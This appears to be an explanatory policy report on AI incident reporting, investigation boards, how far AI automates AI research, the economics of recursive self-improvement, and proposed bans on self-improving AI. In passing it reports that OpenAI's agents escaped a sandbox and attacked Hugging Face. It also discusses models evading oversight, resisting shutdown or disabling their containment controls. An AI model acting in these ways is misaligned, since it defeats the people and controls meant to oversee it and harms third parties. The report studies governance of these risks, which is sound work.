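Companies will also worry that reporting a failure could lead to a lawsuit. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate reporting from liability under the AI Act and set up independent investigators, as aviation does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or credit with regulators, for companies that disclose near misses.

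Protecting companies that report near misses has little downside because nobody has suffered harm that needs compensation, but protecting them after a break-in would be unfair to the victims. The FAA's conditions draw a reasonable line because they exclude accidents and crimes. Under such conditions, OpenAI might have received immunity for reporting the outage on 4 July, but not for the attack on Hugging Face a week later. A law could also keep the report out of court and leave victims free to prove their case with other evidence. The heaviest penalties would then fall on companies that hid a failure, which is the conduct a reporting law most needs to deter.

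Another objection is that officials would receive too many trivial reports to handle. The last row of Kesari's table gives this some support, because identity-theft reports rose where organisations had to disclose even breaches they considered harmless. Kesari found little evidence that the extra notices had merely prompted more people to complain. Perhaps people stop reading notices when they receive too many, but those notices went to consumers rather than officials. NASA's analysts screen more than 10,000 reports a month, so a well-staffed office can cope with a large volume, although an AI agent's records take far longer to examine than a pilot's description of a flight. Routine reports are also useful in bulk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this kind of reporting a critical first step towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation.

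A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is meant to limit the reporting burden. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Their developers would send the department a first report within a week and add to it later. They would have to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, so the bill would cover many near misses. It also protects sensitive information, which makes it closer to confidential reporting than to public reporting.

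### An investigation board for AI

A bill from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a further proposal for such a board on 18 November.

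SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* points out that AI companies now largely control the investigations of break-ins by their own models. A board with subpoena power would address this weakness. It could have demanded the earlier records that OpenAI kept outside METR and Redwood Research's investigation.

However, the board's remit might be too narrow. SC Media describes it as covering attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, which might exclude Hugging Face and would probably exclude an Australian agency. ExecutiveGov's description is broader and includes other non-federal systems. The board would have no regulatory powers. It would start from a worse position than the NTSB because the FAA can order airlines to adopt the NTSB's recommendations, while no federal agency has comparable authority over frontier developers.

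### Can the government compel disclosure?

American disclosure laws must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. Whether a court upholds such a law can depend on how strictly it reviews the law. Under the most lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, the government may generally require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Stricter tests require a closer fit between a law and its purpose.

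xAI has challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But Lawfare reports that he reviewed the law more closely than courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure rules, and said xAI could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where a July brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) argues for the *Zauderer* test.

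A defeat for California would threaten laws that make companies publish accounts of their failures. Laws that require confidential reports to a regulator should be easier to defend, because the company does not have to address the public. A company would also have a better argument against having to publish a judgement, such as whether the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe, than against having to publish facts, such as which system an agent entered and what it copied. An investigation board could avoid much of the problem by collecting the evidence under subpoena and publishing its own account, since the government would then be speaking for itself.

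## How far does AI already build AI?

Outsiders have few ways to find out how much of AI development AI itself is doing. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. Their announcements are easy to misread, because people describe four different things as AI building AI:

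1. AI writes code that people have asked for and then review.
2. AI speeds up researchers, so the same staff can test more ideas in a month.
3. AI runs research tasks under supervision. A person sets the question, and an agent plans the work, does it and reports back.
4. In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), a model designs and builds its successor with almost no human involvement.

A company can make a lot of progress on one of these without getting much closer to the next. For instance, an agent may run an experiment perfectly but still rely on a person to decide that it is worth running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that greater use of AI in research does not by itself show that a self-improving process exists. The process is self-improving only if the improvements from one round make it easier to find more in the next.

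### What the companies report

The table places the main figures for 2026 on this scale. Anthropic and OpenAI reported all of them about themselves.

| Measure | Result | What the company counts | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Over 80% in May | Lines added to production code that it can attribute to Claude | Writing code |
| Anthropic's staff poll | About 4 times the output in March | Median estimate from 130 research employees, compared with having no AI | Speeding up researchers |
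| OpenAI's agent effort | 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in August | Work logged by agents in its research organisation | Speeding up researchers |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | 26% in August | Research and development in which Claude can do most of a task while a person supervises | Running tasks under supervision |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Goal reached by September | Ability to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Running tasks under supervision |
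| OpenAI's unaided agents | 46%, reported in November | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without human help | Running tasks under supervision |

The figure for code is the easiest to interpret. Anthropic says that before February 2025 Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code. The company's leaders have also given a higher current figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be a slight underestimate, because some of the remaining lines were written by other software rather than by people. But the figure measures only who wrote the code. Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the work, and review has become a bottleneck.

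Measuring how far AI speeds up research is much harder. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff's estimate, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers less productive. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain to METR in the autumn, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, though METR estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled in speed.

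OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures effort rather than results. As recently as June, the agents' total effort was below the human staff's, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of model time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but an agent's day of work may be worth far less than a researcher's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

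Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring supervised research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed less than 1% of its AI research and development at AL4 in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It placed more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

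That is a large change in six months, but the index depends on how Slack messages and other internal Anthropic records are interpreted. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The share of work attributed to Claude also may not match its contribution to progress. If people still make the most important decisions, the index could rise a long way before they became dispensable.

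OpenAI set its own goal of building a "research intern" and judged the result by its own measurements. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the target in October 2025, along with one for a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The definition allows a lot of human help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successful runs over six months needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. The agents also rarely did high-level planning.

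OpenAI's November figures are similarly uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An average across such different tasks is weak evidence of whether agents could build a whole model, since consistently failing one task could be enough to stop them.

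### Can agents do research on their own?

AI agents do best when someone has already set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The result depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training.

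Anthropic also gave agents the more open problem of how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

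Choosing what to do next is a different skill, which researchers often call taste. Anthropic tested it on 129 moments from real work sessions, chosen because the researcher had gone off course. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. The improvement since November is evidence of progress, but the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

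Cunningham and colleagues cite other studies, with mixed results. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings relative to people's ideas. But in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both research taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to give a failure rate, and developers have since released stronger models. In developers' own tests, recent models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems.

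### When would progress feed itself?

Even if AI did all the research, progress might not speed up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this does not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

The balance between these effects depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same level of ability with half the computing power. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

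Suppose that AI does all the research and the company's hardware stays the same. After software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for every doubling in efficiency, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time it takes, relative to the last:

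2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 2, this comes to about 0.71, so each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, the second would take eight and a half months and the third six months. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, though physical limits would stop the process long before that. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

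### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives an *r* of 1, on the boundary.

The data are not good enough to determine which side of the boundary is correct. The assumption about efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026). The table converts each estimate into a value of *r*, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

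| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | More than 3 times as long |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 | About 15% longer |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 | The same |
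| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 | About 8% shorter |
| Ho | All stages of training | 10 times | 2.1 | About 30% shorter |

The highest value of *r* may be too high, because research effort has probably grown more than threefold in the past year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster, the same efficiency gains imply a lower *r*. The record of other industries is also some reason for caution, since steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research.

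The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more research a company gets from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. If *r* is 1, research has to speed up by the same factor to keep pace, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to keep pace.

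The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If Anthropic's engineers have become four times as productive since then, as they reported in the spring, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. At that rate, one doubling in software efficiency would make research about 50% faster, but the next doubling would need twice as much work. Each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last, so the process would not sustain itself.

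This calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues stress. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and research needs more than labour, so the true return could be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return appears to be rising. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and data, and those lead to better models still. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

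This result is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without more staff or chips, and Anthropic keeps adding both.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Whether AI research could speed up without more chips depends heavily on how much computing power its experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. If a company doubled its AI researchers without buying more chips, each would have half as much computing power for experiments. The extra researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, but at some point they would be waiting for results.

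Nobody knows how soon that would happen. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research from variation in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. A direct test would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

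More efficient software should ease the shortage of computing power, since developers could train an equally capable test model with less of it. But Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in training methods have brought most of their gains at large scale. If that continues, a company with fixed hardware might discover better methods without being able to benefit fully from them. METR, however, tentatively found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, though OpenAI expects that computing power could become a bigger constraint as other obstacles disappear.

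Other parts of the work could cause the same problem. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that process, overall efficiency would only double. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, so Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that stall when the remaining work becomes the constraint. The models might also become excellent at improving software without becoming much better at jobs with no clear measure of success. Some research steps may also have to wait for others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an essay in which Phil Trammell, one of the paper's authors, argues that limits on parallel work could delay explosive progress even after AI has automated research.

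### How soon could full RSI arrive?

Some people close to the industry expect AI to build AI with little or no human help within about two years. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. After METR published its assessment, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and got near-full automation by the end of 2027.

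Anthropic was more cautious in its June essay, which Clark co-wrote. It thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do much of the development while people still set the direction and judged the results. The length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and if that continues, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. Even then, AI might not be able to run a whole development programme.

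People who expect slower progress can point to the agents' weak planning, the limits on computing power and the low estimates of *r*. Forecasters were also fairly sceptical before the recent acceleration. In a study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predictions, gave 8%. Growth could triple in speed with people still in charge, so these were not forecasts of full RSI.

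Some sceptical forecasts have proved too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR was surprised too. These errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that full RSI is decades away. But the dates based on Anthropic's index are weak, because they depend on the last tasks being as easy to automate as the first. An index that rises from 1% to 26% in six months could level off at 80% if agents remain poor at deciding what to study.

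Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates. But CSET cautions that even with better indicators, an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

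## What would a ban on self-improving AI forbid?

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) does not exist yet, but AI already does much of the work of building AI. A ban therefore has to separate the process people fear from ordinary research at the same companies. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has enacted such a ban, and the proposals differ widely in what they would forbid. Four cases help to compare them:

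- **Coding assistant.** A researcher asks an AI system to write part of a training program, then checks the code.
- **Hyperparameter search.** A program looks for the best settings for a training run, such as how far the weights move at each step. It tries hundreds of combinations and keeps the one that works best.
- **Overnight agents.** AI agents run experiments all night to find a better training method. In the morning, researchers read the results and decide what to use.
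- **Unattended successor.** A model chooses the data and methods for its successor, trains it and sets it to work on the next model, with nobody supervising.

Supporters of a ban mainly want to stop the last case. Few people object to the first two, which are routine. The overnight agents are the hardest case because frontier developers increasingly work in a similar way.

### From Good to the Beijing statement

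I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion started this debate, did not want a ban. He thought human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes his definition of such a machine as one that can "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever."

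The Asilomar AI Principles, produced at a 2017 conference in California, called for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly. A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, went further when they met in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed on several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

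The Beijing statement is not binding, but its wording is more careful than that of some later bills. It covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not get around it by arguing that a model had improved its successor rather than itself. It requires both human approval and assistance. A manager who approved an entire training run with one click and did nothing more would meet only the first requirement.

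However, the statement says that no system should be *able* to do this. Read literally, it applies to a model that could train a successor, even if its developer never lets it try. Nearly every later proposal has the same problem of whether to forbid an ability or an act.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, but a press release from Sanders' office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes "forthcoming legislation". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) confirms that they had announced the bill earlier in the month and that it did not yet have a number. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles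 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Three parts of the bill could affect self-improvement. The first permanently bans building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

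The sponsors appear to have narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. The summary that Sanders and Casar released with the September announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems able to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Under the definition in the later release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduced, a system must exceed people across "most domains".

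Even the narrower version sets a lower bar than other definitions of superintelligence. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", CBS News reports. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, refers to long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to CongressDocket. The Sanders–Casar release does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how a court should count domains when a model might beat most people at most written tests but be unable to run a small business.

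This ban applies to a system based on its capabilities, regardless of how it acquired them. A company could let a model train its successor unattended as long as neither met the ban's definition. If the successor did meet it, the company would have broken the law, but the process lawmakers wanted to prevent would already have happened.

The second part would immediately pause the development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the company would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment.

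The pause would apply whether people or AI did the research. A company could not train a new model above the threshold even if its engineers wrote every line of code themselves. Below the threshold, the pause would allow even a model that trained its successor unattended, so the other parts of the bill would have to prevent that.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. By an estimate in Hot Air, the leading models use about 100 times as much computing power as the bill's threshold. If software efficiency triples every year, developers could match those models within the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over four years. If it rises tenfold a year, the highest recent estimate, they could do so in two. Self-improving AI would shorten that time, so the threshold would fail soonest in the situation the bill is meant to prevent. The new department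 would presumably need the power to lower it.

### Would the bill ban AI that develops AI?

The third part deals with self-improvement more directly, but accounts of its effect conflict. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. According to Stan, the bill's summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. In the release, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans."

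If these characteristics are treated as a warning sign, officials would examine a model that has them. The release also makes the department responsible for supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would allow a developer to fix a model and keep it. An immediate ban on models with these characteristics, by contrast, could make many current systems illegal.

The phrase "modify its own functions" is particularly broad. An AI agent can edit the instructions, memory and tools that determine what it does next, although the model does not normally rewrite its weights while it works. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that leading models can already write and refine their own software. If that counts as modifying their functions, a ban on the ability would cover the model behind an ordinary coding assistant, even if nobody used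 it for AI research.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects on libertarian grounds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong if a precursor characteristic is enough to make a system illegal, but much weaker if it only triggers an inspection. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court would follow the text of the law rather than his assurance.

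The penalties make precise wording more important. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a ban on certain abilities could lead them to break the law unknowingly.

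Even the word "superintelligence" has become less precise. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order does not change the meaning of any statute, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition, according to EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence*. If Congress adopted a definition that covered AI in general, a law against superintelligence would need its own definition.

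### Khanna's bill

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was still planning his Human Control Over AI Act at the end of September, when he gave CNBC a summary. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also require human involvement in any change a model makes to its basic goals or to the controls that confine it and shut it down. Both bans would last until the government had set up safeguards and a new agency had approved the activity, so the bill is closer to a licensing system than a permanent ban.

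The second half of the ban is fairly clear. Investigators could examine whether a model had disabled its shutdown control, and few legitimate research projects require a model to do that without permission. But if a model escaped through a hole in its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, the company could argue that the model had evaded its containment without changing it.

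The half about self-improvement is less clear, partly because Khanna has described his target in several ways. On 12 September, he called for a ban on AI "able to improve itself and exceed human capability", according to The Tribune. Two weeks later, he told NBC that he meant "AI that can train itself" and is no longer trained by people, as IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". A law that required both abilities would not cover a system that improved itself but kept its objectives, whereas under the summary given to CNBC, either ability would be enough.

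Khanna said on NBC that such technology did not yet exist and that governments should act before it did. Whether it existed depends on how it is defined. In 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do some of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. AI had improved the process that produces the models it runs on, so in a loose sense recursive self-improvement had begun. But AlphaEvolve had not done this on its own, since people had chosen the problem and put the solution to use.

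Read literally, Khanna's words could also forbid too little. A model that trains a successor has not changed itself, and one successor does not make the process recursive. A company could argue that it had broken no rule until the successor trained a third model, by which time people might be losing control. The final text could close this gap by explicitly covering successors, as the Beijing statement does, and by applying from the first one.

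Khanna also supports the Sanders–Casar bill, which he says specifically targets recursively self-improving AI. He wants a US treaty with China that would ban such systems too.

### The UK bill and MIRI's draft treaty

A bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, Perrigo (2026) reported on 8 September in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A ban defined only by superintelligence would have the same weakness as the first part of the Sanders–Casar bill, because a company could fully automate its research until the result was superintelligent. To stop the process earlier, a law needs to regulate research or training as well as the finished system.

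The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, includes both in the draft treaty it published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold, and monitor smaller runs down to 10²² FLOP. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP.

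The treaty would also stop research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, somebody will eventually be able to build a dangerous model below any fixed compute threshold. Restricting that research would keep the threshold useful for longer.

The drawback is that the treaty would prohibit much more. It would apply to a human researcher who worked out a better training algorithm alone, because the algorithm would be just as useful to anyone trying to build superintelligence. It would preserve access to current AI applications considered safe, but many improvements that make AI cheaper for hospitals or schools also make it cheaper to train a dangerous model. MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

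Khanna says he consulted MIRI, METR and Palisade Research, another safety nonprofit. But the ban, as he summarizes it, is much narrower than MIRI's treaty. It would let people keep improving AI as long as the models did not do so on their own.

### The companies' thresholds

Some developers' safety policies already define when an AI's ability to do AI research becomes dangerous. Most of these capability thresholds trigger extra safeguards rather than an outright ban. The table uses OpenAI's policy of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy since its February 2026 rewrite.

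| Company | What counts as reaching the threshold | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated. Signs include an agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
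| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Strengthen security and review safety, including before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic | AI compresses about two years of earlier progress into one | Explain the risks and its safeguards in published reports |

Meta is missing from the table because its 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta did promise to stop developing a model whose risk in those areas was too high.

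OpenAI's promise to halt comes closest to a legal ban, but a company can change its own policy. Sanders' office points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

The thresholds have a clear advantage over the bills because they measure the speed of progress, which could become dangerous even if people still approve every step. An Anthropic researcher who uses agents to do two years' work in one contributes to the acceleration whether or not someone reviews the agents' code. Laws that ban only unattended self-improvement would not cover such work.

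But speed is a poor basis for a criminal law. Even METR's long assessment of Anthropic left the company's speed uncertain. A speed threshold can reasonably trigger a review, but a prosecutor would have a much harder time proving beyond reasonable doubt that a company had crossed it.

### Testing the definitions

The next table applies the main definitions to the four cases, assuming that a frontier developer is building a new model above 10²⁵ FLOP and that none of its systems is superintelligent yet. Accounts of the Sanders–Casar precursor clause differ, so the table uses the strictest reading, in which having the ability is enough to break the law.

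| Definition | Coding assistant | Hyperparameter search | Overnight agents | Unattended successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, applied to acts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people approve and assist | Forbidden |
| Khanna's summary | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until a system meets the definition |
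| Sanders–Casar pause | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sanders–Casar precursor clause, strictest reading | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless progress is fast enough | Halt |

The pause and the treaty forbid everything in the table because they prohibit building the model at all. That would be broader than necessary if the aim were only to keep people involved in AI research. But their supporters believe that more capable models are dangerous in themselves, at least until governments can make them safe, so it would be unfair to criticise the proposals as badly drafted bans on automation.

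The superintelligence ban is too narrow to count as a ban on self-improvement, since it allows even the unattended successor for a while. A strict reading of the precursor clause would go too far, because it could outlaw a researcher's coding assistant for something it was able to do but was not doing. Khanna's summary and the Beijing statement come closest to separating the cases, although both leave it unclear whether the overnight agents would be legal.

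A statute banning "AI that builds AI" would be too broad because it could cover hyperparameter search, the search for better model settings, which developers have automated for years. It could also cover a neural network that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained in 2016 to design other networks, though their system could not take over the rest of AI research. A sensible law would exclude programs that only search within limits people have set. But an agent can also be told to search within limits, so the exclusion would need to specify how wide those limits may be. Otherwise a company could describe an entire research programme as a search for better settings.

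Whether a ban would forbid the overnight agents depends on what human review means. If the agents run 300 experiments, spending ten minutes on each result would take a researcher 50 hours, so the researcher will probably read a summary that the agents wrote and look closely at a few experiments. The company could truthfully state that a person had approved the new training method, but it would be much less clear whether that person had understood it well enough to notice a flaw.

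A better definition could require a named person to approve any change discovered by AI before it goes into the training of a new frontier model, and require that person to have enough time and evidence to reject it. AI agents could then continue to experiment on small models overnight, and researchers would have to understand only the changes they wanted to keep, which might be three out of 300. The law would also have to cover successors explicitly, so that a company could not hand over the decision to a different model.

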